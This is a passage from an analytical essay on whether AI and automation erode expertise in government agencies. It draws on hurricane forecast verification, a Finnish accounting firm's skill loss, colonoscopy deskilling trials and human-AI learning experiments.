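The other group of critics would say that this discussion attributes too much of the loss of expertise to software. Caputo notes that the federal workforce is smaller relative to the population than it was in the 1960s, although the public expects more of it. The layoffs of 2025 followed an order from President Trump, and in 2026 his administration made career officials in many policy posts easier to dismiss. Automation did not cause the recent departures from the FDA either.

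Many agencies never had much technical knowledge to lose. According to a Hertie School policy brief, governments hesitate to use AI largely because they lack in-house data scientists. The GAO still lists buying and managing federal computer systems as a high-risk area, despite annual spending of more than $100 billion. The best-known failure is probably HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, which broke down at its launch in 2013.

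Engstrom and colleagues gave this view its fullest support in their survey of 142 federal agencies and their subdivisions. Computer scientists on the team rated only 12% of the AI uses they found as highly sophisticated, though for many uses there was too little public detail to judge firmly. The report's main staffing recommendation is that technical capacity "must come from within". Technologists who work beside an agency's officials learn what the law requires and what the task involves, so they tend to build tools that suit both. They can also judge what a contractor is offering. The agency has to pay for such people and replace its outdated data systems. Universities, nonprofits and prize competitions can help.

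In-house work was already common, accounting for 53% of the uses in the survey. Brookings more recently found that contractors were involved in 72% of deployed uses, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because agency staff may lead a project in which a contractor also takes part.

Cuéllar was one of the four lead authors. The four evidently saw no conflict between urging agencies to build capacity and fearing that programs would destroy it. They warned that badly managed AI could "hollow out the human expertise inside agencies with few compensating gains". This repeats his 2016 argument but adds that the outcome depends on management.

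### Contracting out as a rival explanation

When an agency contracts out a task, the contractor's employees get practice at the task and the agency's officials learn to manage a contract, whether the contractor uses nurses, clerks or a neural network. A University of Birmingham project on government AI also found that relying solely on private partners risks producing tools that lack policy expertise.

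Outside suppliers can also gain a reason to keep the government incapable. Caputo gives the example of tax software companies, which have lobbied against simpler filing systems because they profit from the complexity.

Contracting makes the cases that support Cuéllar harder to interpret. When Arkansas replaced its nurses' assessments with an outside algorithm, it automated the task and contracted it out at the same time. Its nurses would have lost the same practice at assessing people if the state had hired a private nursing company instead, so this case alone cannot show whether the algorithm or the decision to stop doing the work in-house was to blame.

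However, a nursing company still employs nurses, some of whom the state could hire back, whereas a program may leave nobody practising the task. If every state bought the same algorithm, no state would have anywhere to recruit from.

The evidence that contracting reduces agencies' expertise is also too weak to establish the claim. HealthCare.gov and the search for COBOL programmers show that governments lacked knowledge they badly needed, but not that they had lost it through contracting. Showing that would require recording what an agency's staff could do before a contract began and testing them again some years into it. Cuéllar's argument lacks the same kind of evidence.

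### Filling a gap and keeping it open

A program that fills a gap that budget cuts created may also help to make the gap permanent. Suppose an office needs 30 toxicologists and can afford 20. Its backlog grows every year, and its director uses the backlog each year to ask the legislature for ten more posts. Then the office buys a program that clears the backlog. The legislature sees no reason to pay for the ten posts, and later sees little reason to replace the toxicologists who retire. After ten years 12 remain. The office might have had 30 without the program, even though no one lost a job to it.

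Or it might still have had 20 and a longer backlog. Legislatures can ignore a shortage for decades, and the EPA was never going to get enough toxicologists to test 80,000 chemicals on animals. The agency probably did lose some expertise to the program where more money was a real possibility, but elsewhere the public gained decisions that nobody would otherwise have made.

A fair test would compare similar offices that have steady budgets and keep the work in-house, only some of which adopt a program. Staff in every office, both new recruits and veterans, would decide a set of difficult cases without the program, once at the start and again after five or ten years. If ability fell only in the offices with the program, people who blame budgets and contracts would have to accept that programs do harm of their own. If it fell equally in both groups, or in neither, Cuéllar's side would need another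 explanation for the loss of expertise.

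## When a program stops assisting experts and replaces them

Cuéllar expected that programs that make experts more valuable today would later make them less needed, but he did not explain how an agency could tell when that had happened. For accuracy, at least, a fairly simple test is whether the expert and the program together do better than the program alone. Many studies instead compare the pair with an unaided expert, which shows whether the program helps the expert. A program can keep helping experts long after they have stopped adding to its accuracy.

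### A worked example

Suppose an agency predicts where storms will come ashore and scores each prediction by how many miles it misses. In this invented example, the program's typical error is 100 miles and the expert's is 110. When the expert adjusts the program's prediction, the error falls to 92. The expert improves on the program despite being less accurate, because the two make partly different mistakes and some of these cancel out. A few years later, a new version has a typical error of 80 miles. When an expert adjusts its predictions, the error rises to 81, so on average the agency would do slightly better to publish them unchanged.

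The expert need not have got any worse in the meantime. Suppose the final prediction is a weighted average of the expert's own view and the program's. Its typical error *E* (strictly, the root-mean-square error) depends on the program's error *P*, the expert's error *H*, the weight *w* that the expert gives to their own view, and the correlation *r* between the two sets of errors:

*E*² = (1 − *w*)²*P*² + *w*²*H*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rPH*

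If *r* is 0.55, the expert and the program often miss in the same direction, but not always. The best weight for the expert's own estimate is at first about 0.39, which gives an error of 92 miles. If the expert keeps that weight after the program improves, the error is 81 miles, compared with 80 for the program alone. Reducing the weight to 0.17 would bring the error down to 78. The expert in this example still knows something useful, but has to defer to the program far more than before to use it, and someone has to work out how much more.

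Officials tend to set budgets by the average error. An official who sees 80 and 81 will reasonably ask why the agency needs experts, since it pays their salaries every year and the occasions when one of them prevented a serious mistake are hard to count. The average can also hide those occasions. Using plain averages this time, suppose the expert makes 49 of every 50 predictions two miles worse and the fiftieth 48 miles better. The average error rises by one mile, as before. If the fiftieth storm is the one heading for a city, the agency should keep the expert.

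An average of past cases is also a poor guide to a kind of case that has not come up yet. An agency must also give reasons for its decisions, and a court is unlikely to accept a program's good track record as a reason. These are valid grounds for keeping an expert who adds nothing on average. But the first two depend on the expert recognising the exceptional case, and someone who has rightly accepted the last 49 predictions may well accept the fiftieth when it is wrong.

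### Snellman's warning

Public weather forecasting offers the best evidence on this, because forecasters have worked with computer guidance since the late 1950s and both can soon be checked against the weather. Leonard Snellman, who headed scientific services for the western region of the US National Weather Service, agreed in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that computers had greatly improved forecasts. But he objected to an idea then popular with some senior managers, to confine forecasters to the first few hours of a forecast and leave the rest to programs.

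Snellman thought many forecasters could already come to work, accept the computer's guidance, put it into words and go home without using their knowledge of meteorology. He called the gradual spread of this habit "meteorological cancer". Managers encouraged it, because they usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who were right to depart from it. Snellman also doubted that people who accepted guidance on ordinary days would perform well in a crisis, and compared them to athletes who never practise.

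As a remedy, Snellman's region began in December 1975 to score each office's rain forecasts by how much they improved on the program's, and sent the offices a weekly ranking. That winter the forecasters produced the best rain forecasts the region had ever issued, and their margin over the program for the later forecast periods was the widest yet. Snellman estimated that combining forecaster and program gave an overall gain of roughly 10% over the program alone. Forecasters in 1976 were therefore still improving on the program, and they seem to have improved on it more once the region began scoring them.

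The region also compared the program's forecasts with those of its forecasters for 16 airports between March and September 1976. When the cloud ceiling fell below 1,000 feet, which matters a great deal to pilots, the program had predicted it 11% of the time and the forecasters 28%. Yet the two received similar scores under the Weather Service's official system, presumably because low cloud is uncommon and most of the score came from easier days.

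Snellman was defending his own profession, and some of his evidence is thin. He suspected that a dip in Chicago's scores was a symptom of the cancer, but admitted that he needed more information to be sure. Still, he supplied a mechanism that Cuéllar's argument lacks. A program can replace experts without getting any better if the experts stop adjusting its output. In the worked example, the error would then rise from 92 miles back to 100. Anyone who ran the test at that point would find no difference between the experts using the program and the program alone, and might conclude that the experts could not improve on it.

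### Hurricane forecasts since 2025

The programs used at the US National Hurricane Center have improved sharply while forecasters were still trying to outperform them. Every six hours, the forecasters consult the output of many programs and issue an official forecast of a storm's position and maximum wind for up to five days ahead. Comparing the official forecast with a single program's forecast is therefore close to testing an expert who uses a program against a program alone.

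The forecasters' advantage was already slim. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), an annual review of the center's accuracy, found that the center's Atlantic track forecasts for 2023 to 2025 were about as skilful as the best automatic blends of several models. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told the news agency AFP that it began using AI models in late June 2025 (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). The most successful so far is Google DeepMind's, which learns patterns from large records of past weather, whereas older models mostly solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, an improvement that Google DeepMind (2026) equated with about a decade of meteorological progress.

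The table shows average errors in 2025 as Cangialosi and colleagues calculated them, using only occasions when both forecasts were available.

| Ocean and lead time | Track, official (nautical miles) | Track, DeepMind | Wind, official (knots) | Wind, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
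| Eastern Pacific, 2 days | 41.1 | 38.7 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's model predicted the storms' tracks more accurately than the forecasters did in five of the six rows, while the forecasters predicted wind strength more accurately in four. One season is a small sample, with fewer than 60 five-day forecasts in each ocean, and the forecasters were only beginning to learn how far to trust the new model.

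By 2026 the forecasters had more experience with DeepMind's model, and the center had built it into some of the blends they consult, but the model still predicted storm tracks more accurately than they did. Through September 6, it beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days, Miami hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). On storm strength it only matched the forecasters, and a blend called HCCA, which corrects other models for their recent biases, did best. Most of these storms were presumably in the Pacific, since the Atlantic did not produce its first hurricane of the season until October. When that hurricane, Isaias, struck the Florida Panhandle, it hit where DeepMind's model had pointed from the start, while conventional models had first favoured Louisiana, according to Meszaros's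 *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

Forecasters with access to DeepMind's output have lately predicted storm tracks less accurately, on average, than the output itself. They could close the gap by copying it, but they don't, partly because they want a forecast to change gradually. A program's predicted track can swing back and forth every six hours, and a county deciding whether to evacuate needs something steadier. Local 10 explains that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had a much smaller average error than the official forecast, but its track jumped about. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

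This is a good defence of the forecasters, but it may not last. Somebody could write a program that smooths DeepMind's track from one run to the next, and the forecasters would then have to beat that program.

The figures that reach the center's funders also barely reflect steadiness. Under a 1993 law on government performance, the center has annual targets for its average error. In 2025 the target for two-day Atlantic track forecasts was 52 nautical miles, and the center narrowly missed it with an average error of 53.4. DeepMind's average, on the somewhat smaller set of forecasts in the table, was 41.4. A budget official who looked only at this target would see little reason to pay for human adjustments to the track.

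### What forecasters still do

The center has kept its specialists. Predicting a storm's track is only part of their job, which also includes knowing which program to trust for which kind of prediction. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks very well but was worse at predicting strength than a simple estimate based on past storms. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction for the model's single forecast, but not for the sets of many forecasts that professionals prefer. Someone who knew only that AI models were now the best could have badly underestimated a storm's strength.

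Specialists also determine what a storm is doing now. Brown told AFP that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out a storm's current structure, and that specialists had become more important than ever. Specialists then issue watches and warnings, and explain the danger to the people who must act on it. Wallace Hogsett, the center's science and operations officer, says they also test new models before anyone relies on them. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, he gave a "resounding 'no'" when asked whether AI will replace the human forecaster.

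Both men are describing their own colleagues' work. Hogsett said that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but the center's own 2025 figures for track forecasts contradict this.

The evidence for the forecasters is better on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Such events are dangerous but uncommon, so an average can hide how well they were forecast. The usual score divides correct predictions by all the occasions when rapid intensification either happened or was forecast, so misses and false alarms both lower it. From 2023 to 2025 the official forecasts scored higher in both oceans than the models Cangialosi and colleagues compared them with. DeepMind's model was in use for only part of the last season, so the comparison is little evidence of whether forecasters can keep this lead. Forecasters also make errors, as in June 2025,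 when they underestimated how much Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it struck southern Mexico.

Hurricane forecasting therefore supports Cuéllar's second step for one task, predicting a storm's track. A program that at first improved the forecasters' track predictions could outdo them within about a year of its introduction. But the center has not yet used it to reduce the number of forecasters, and they still appear to improve forecasts when a storm suddenly strengthens.

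### Experiments on people working with AI

Experiments in other fields suggest that the forecasters' trouble with track is fairly typical. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone.

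When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54. In one set of experiments, all with the same design, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the experts best able to supervise a program are those who still do the task better than it does.

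In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI, which produces text or images. They drew on 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the first review. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are not enough to predict what would happen in any particular office. But the two reviews found effects in the same direction from largely separate evidence, even though AI improved a great deal between them.

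Medical imaging is a closer parallel to expert work in agencies, and the gap between AI and people is smaller there. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled studies of how well AI and human readers find broken bones on scans. AI alone caught 89% of fractures, people using AI 88%, and people without it 83%, with similar rates of false alarms. The first two figures are nearly level, like the 80 and 81 in the worked example, though only three studies covered people using AI.

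In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, which is also how many agencies keep a human in charge. The review found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. If the hypothesis is right, an agency might get more from its experts by giving them whole parts of the job than by having them approve everything the program does. The program would then openly replace them on the remaining parts, and they would get less practice at those.

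### Decisions that nobody scores

Hurricane forecasters learn within five days how wrong they were, and in 2025 the National Hurricane Center could score 240 Atlantic forecasts against a careful reconstruction of each storm's path. Few agency decisions can be checked this way. The EPA sees the results of approving a pesticide, sometimes decades later, but when it refuses to register one, nobody sprays it, so nobody learns whether it would have done any harm.

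Disability claims have no outcome against which an agency can check decisions. If the agency scores a program by how often it agrees with examiners, the program can never outscore them, however inconsistent they are, because the measure treats their decisions as correct. An agency that compares cost per claim instead will nearly always find the program cheaper. Neither measure can show when experts have stopped adding accuracy, so the agency may replace them years too early, or keep them approving the program's decisions when their involvement makes those decisions slightly worse.

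Without a score, Veterans Affairs also can't tell whether its raters have the habit that worried Snellman, so their low override rate is hard to interpret. Snellman's region had scores, so it could rank its offices every week and watch them improve.

Agencies probably also see new kinds of case more often than weather forecasters do, because claimants, companies and their lawyers can learn what a program rewards and change what they submit, whereas a forecast does not change a storm's course. A program that outperformed the examiners on last year's claims may therefore do worse on next year's, and its past average could not reveal that risk.

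An agency can create a score if it is willing to pay for one. It could take a few hundred closed claims, remove the decisions, and have a panel of senior examiners discuss and decide each one afresh. It could then count how often the program alone matched the panel, and how often ordinary examiners using the program did. The random sample that Engstrom and colleagues proposed, in which people decide some cases without the program, would not be enough by itself because it does not measure how examiners perform with the program. The panel would also make mistakes, but its members would have more time for each claim than anyone has for an ordinary one.

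## Whether skills fade when a program does the work

Hurricane forecasters still produce a forecast for every storm, so they stay in practice even where a program is more accurate. The risk to an agency is greater when its staff stop doing a task altogether. The most detailed study of such a case is of a Finnish accounting firm. Its accountants left one difficult job to a program for years, and then their managers took the program away.

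### The accountants who lost their program

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them accountants and managers at the firm. The researchers first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), after 18 interviews. They had gone to the firm to ask about automation in general, and learned of the trouble only because three accountants mentioned they were struggling.

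The job was tracking the value that fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, lose over time. Finnish companies may record this loss differently in their accounts and in their tax returns. In an invented example, a €100,000 machine might lose €10,000 in its first year in the accounts and €25,000 in the tax return. Someone has to record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward, or the mismatch grows from year to year and its source becomes hard to trace. The law offers little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

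The program did nearly all of the fixed-asset accounting. An accountant typed in what an asset had cost and how the client wanted to write it off. The program calculated the figures, allocated the differences and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. In 2015 the firm's managers replaced it with a general accounting system because they wanted a single system for everything. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

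Before the change, the accountants had asked for certain features in the new system, but they could not ask for everything the old program did because they did not know all of it. The planners left out what they called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences. One accountant recalled that a year went by before anyone noticed it was missing. By then the firm had also lost the one colleague responsible for knowing the rules, who disliked the decision and left soon after it.

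Recovery was slow. Consultants from the old program's vendor traced the missing differences and corrected the tax reports. The accountants studied the tax rules and the program's manual, and worked out its method from old client files they could still open. They wrote manuals of their own, and managers made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving.

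The two papers date some of these events differently. In 2018 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote that the firm had used the program for over a decade, starting in 2005. In 2023 they wrote that it had installed the program in 2008 and used it for seven years. In the later paper, clients and the tax office asked about errors within months of the change, while in the earlier one the differences went unallocated for two years. The main finding holds either way, but the discrepancies are a reminder that the evidence consists largely of people's memories. Nobody tested the accountants before the program arrived, and only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves.

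### How reliance feeds on itself

The program hardly ever made a mistake, so the accountants came to assume it was right and gradually stopped checking it. Researchers call this automation complacency. One accountant answered the tax office's queries by pasting in whatever text the program supplied. Another stopped listening in training sessions, because the vendor would build any change in the law into the program. The program could show how it had reached a figure, but the accountants seldom used this feature.

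Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a loop. People rely on a program because a task is tedious and difficult. The program does the task well, so they become complacent. They pay less attention to how the work is done, to changes in the rules and to whether the results make sense, and their skill falls. The task is then harder to do by hand than it was before they had the program, which gives them more reason to rely on it.

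A similar loop developed among the firm's managers. The accountants had more time for other work, which was good for the firm, so managers saw no reason to insist on training. They sent one person on outside courses and encouraged the others to go, but nobody checked what the others knew.

The researchers also think the accountants relied on the program more because it included explanations. The accountants felt safe knowing an explanation was available. This is discouraging for agencies that hope to protect their expertise by buying programs that include explanations, since the explanations help only if somebody reads them.

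The loop is plausible, and it passed a check with professional accountants. But the researchers built it from interviews, using an existing pattern from management theory in which a quick fix gradually weakens the lasting solution. Evidence from a single firm cannot show how strong each link is, or how often the loop stops because someone becomes curious or a client complains.

The accountants' behaviour was also more sensible than the word "complacency" suggests. Checking a program that is always right wastes time, and the firm came to harm only when its managers removed the program. The accountants pleaded to have its functions back. Someone who thinks agencies can safely forget old skills could fairly say that the firm's mistake was to drop a good program. But the managers made that mistake partly because nobody could tell them everything the program did, and a firm that doesn't know what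 a program does can't judge well whether it needs it.

### Forgetting a skill and never acquiring it

The study centres on two accountants, whom the researchers call Sue and Amy. Sue had worked at the firm for 15 years and had handled fixed assets before the program came, but she forgot how. Amy arrived at about the same time as the program and, according to the 2018 paper, had never done the work without it. According to the 2023 paper, however, she had experience of standard cases but not of difficult ones. The term "skill erosion" usually covers both women's situations, though only Sue lost a skill she once had.

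An agency could easily miss what happened to Amy. If it tested the same examiners every year, it would see Sue's score fall, but Amy's would start low and stay there. To detect the problem, the agency would have to compare recruits who began their careers using the program to earlier recruits at the same career stage. It would need to have tested the earlier recruits at that stage, which few offices would think to do.

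Newcomers may also be harder to help. Sue could presumably recognise the right procedure when she saw it again, but Amy had to learn it from the beginning, in an office where few people could teach her. Joona Ruissalo, one of the researchers, said in an interview for Athow's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...* (2025) that junior employees who mostly evaluate an AI's output have fewer chances to become experienced.

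### Doctors on the days without AI

Unlike the accounting study, research on colonoscopy counts what experts find with and without a program. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the centres used AI on some days and not on others. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the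 648 patients they examined without AI. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten how to spot an adenoma within three months, especially since they were still examining almost half of their patients without AI. A lapse of attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. An agency should worry about that too, but the remedy would be different, because a doctor who has stopped looking carefully can start doing so again right away.

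The patients may also have changed. On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no more than before they had it. Either the AI helped very little or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They examined nearly twice as many patients in the second period as in the first. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences between the patients.

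*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and neither the average number of adenomas found per patient nor the number of advanced adenomas found fell significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of clinicians losing skill outside this study.

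A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it.

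| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. The group's apparent gain after the AI was removed almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. The experienced doctors barely changed. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The harm may therefore last only while doctors are still using AI.

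This null result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which an inattentive doctor is probably most likely to miss.

Other studies are more encouraging but have their own weaknesses. Okumura and colleagues, whose work Pedersen and colleagues summarise, found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, and that those who were initially good at it improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". But doctors also gain experience in three years, which could hide some loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy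 training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors.

### Learning with AI help

Experiments on learners bear more directly on Amy's problem, and researchers can control them better by assigning AI at random. Several have found harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked through fraction problems, some of them with AI for the first 12. Those with AI solved more problems than the others and gave up less often, but after the researchers took it away, they solved fewer and gave up more often. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares experiments of this kind, puts the harm at about 0.42 standard deviations across trials with 1,222 people. The harm fell mainly on those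 who had asked the AI for solutions instead of hints.

Professionals can suffer the same effect when they are learning something new. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools, some of them with AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they had not finished the work significantly faster. Developers who had handed the task over to the AI scored lowest.

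But AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test without it. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of that. Some of the advantage remained a week later, although both groups had forgotten part of what they had learned. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, students who asked the AI to explain ideas gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. One weakness of the evidence is that students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test.

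How the AI helps seems to explain much of the disagreement. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises, high-school students with unrestricted AI did better while practising mathematics but worse afterwards without it. A version designed to guide students through the work avoided most of the harm. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between students who asked for explanations and students who asked for answers, because those students chose how to use the AI. The ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

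Some experiments found no clear effect on skill. In a study of 117 people writing essays, Fan and colleagues gave some of them ChatGPT, which improved their essays but did not change how much they learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI helped people at a game while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage afterwards. Only those who had often explained their thinking to the AI went on to play better than people who had never had it.

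In that experiment, the better people played with AI, the worse they tended to play without it. After playing unaided, those who had been helped still rated their own success more highly than the others did. In the logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores with AI also overstated what they could do later on their own. An office that judges its recruits by the work they produce with a program will therefore tend to overestimate their skill.

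Asking the staff is no more reliable. Sue and Amy felt no concern while their skills were fading. By contrast, Scientific American reported a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills to AI, but so far the evidence that physicians are losing them is much weaker than the evidence about the accountants.

### How fast expertise might fall and return

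None of these studies followed an office for years while measuring what its staff could do. A simple calculation can at least show how a loss might build up. Suppose that an office's expertise stands at 100 when its staff do all the work themselves. Each year it loses a fraction, *d*, as people forget things, leave or fall behind a changing subject, and it gains something from practice:

*next year's expertise* = (1 − *d*) × *this year's expertise* + *practice*

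As an illustration, suppose *d* is 0.2 and a full year's practice adds 20. An office with expertise of 100 then loses 20 and gains 20 each year, so it stays at 100. If a program takes over 80% of the cases, practice adds only 4 a year, and expertise falls to 84 after one year, 71 after two and 46 after five. If the office then gives up the program and returns to full practice, it needs about seven and a half years to reach 90. It regains 11 points in the first of those years but only about 3 in the seventh, because the more expertise it has, the more it loses each year.

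The result depends heavily on *d*. In this table, full practice always adds just enough to hold expertise at 100.

| *d* | Expertise after five years with the program | Years of full practice to return to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82 | 11.6 |
| 0.1 | 67 | 11.3 |
| 0.2 | 46 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 26 | 3.9 |

In this model, an office that forgets faster (a higher *d*) also recovers faster, because its staff must have learned more from each year of practice to hold expertise at 100. In real offices, forgetting and relearning may not be so closely linked.

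It is hard to say which row in the table is closest to a real agency. Economists have studied organisational forgetting in manufacturing, and the classic example is Lanier Benkard's research on aircraft production. But a factory's rate of forgetting reflects layoffs, model changes and the repetition of physical tasks, so it is a poor guide to an office of examiners. The colonoscopy results don't show which row fits either. Detection in Poland fell by about a fifth in three months, faster than any row allows, while the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss.

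The calculation also assumes that staff learn nothing from the cases the program decides. If they check those cases properly, and checking is worth half as much practice as deciding, expertise after five years is 73 instead of 46. The Finnish accountants were legally responsible for checking the program's reports, but out of complacency they sent them off unread and so missed this practice.

Newcomers learn partly from colleagues, and this affects the results more than anything else. If half of what practice teaches depends on how much expertise the office still has, the decline is only slightly steeper, with expertise at 44 after five years instead of 46. But returning to 90 takes more than 16 years, because there are fewer people to learn from. If everything that practice teaches depends on existing experts, expertise falls to 42 and stays there even with full practice, which only replaces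 what the office loses each year.

An office in that position would have to bring in expertise from outside, as the Finnish firm did. The firm had the vendor's consultants, the chamber of commerce's courses and a head of department who still knew the work well. This probably explains how it made clear progress in about two years. An agency could hope to do the same if people elsewhere practise and teach its subject.

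### From firms and clinics to agencies

The accountants' work closely resembles that of a benefits or tax office. They applied complicated rules that changed every year, were legally responsible for the results and depended on an outside vendor. Their loss of skill does not seem specific to private business. Unlike the firm, a large agency can protect itself by keeping some examiners working by hand while the rest use the program. But it may find lost skills harder to replace, because it could be the only place where anyone does its particular work, whereas any accountant in Finland might know how to handle fixed assets.

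The doctors' results carry over less well to desk work, because spotting a polyp on a moving image takes quick perception. Desk work requires little of that, or of the fast physical skills that Bainbridge described. Most of the learning experiments lasted hours or weeks, and many of the participants had little reason to care about the skill afterwards. The experiments are more relevant to an agency's recruits than to its veterans, but even recruits differ from those participants because their careers depend on becoming good at the job. None of these studies measured organisational expertise, such as whether an office still knows why it dropped a certain test.

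Most research on officials has not examined whether their skills fade. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) surveyed 3,362 public employees in ten countries about their workloads, their use of AI and their attitudes to it, but did not test what they can do without it. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a field experiment, AI made work on documents faster and better but lowered the quality of data analysis by 12%. The experiment measured work done with AI, so it does not show whether people's skills later improved or declined.

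Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, reviewed research on which kinds of program still need skilled users. In one study, a chatbot that suggested documents to customer service workers raised the productivity of novices by 34% and did little for experienced workers. Experience still helped in tasks where people had to judge the program's suggestions and add their own, including searching for earlier patents and coding medical records. Patent searching is close to agency work, so this is mildly encouraging. But Crowston and Bolici use "deskilling" to mean that a job needs less skill, not that a person loses it. A program that still needs skilled users gives an agency a reason to train them, but the agency may not do so.

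Finding out what is happening inside agencies is also getting harder. *AI and the public administration* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), a report by three French state inspectorates, estimated that up to 40% of public officials might be using AI without any official arrangement. An agency whose staff do this cannot tell from the programs it has bought who is still practising a skill. To measure its examiners' unaided ability, it would have to watch them decide cases without chatbots, approved or not.

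## Whether an agency can supervise a program whose work it can no longer do

Losing a skill matters much less to an agency that can still tell when its program goes wrong. Supervising a program involves noticing its errors, finding their causes, and correcting the program or switching it off. The lost skill helps with all of these tasks, but an agency can do some of them without it.

### What supervision takes

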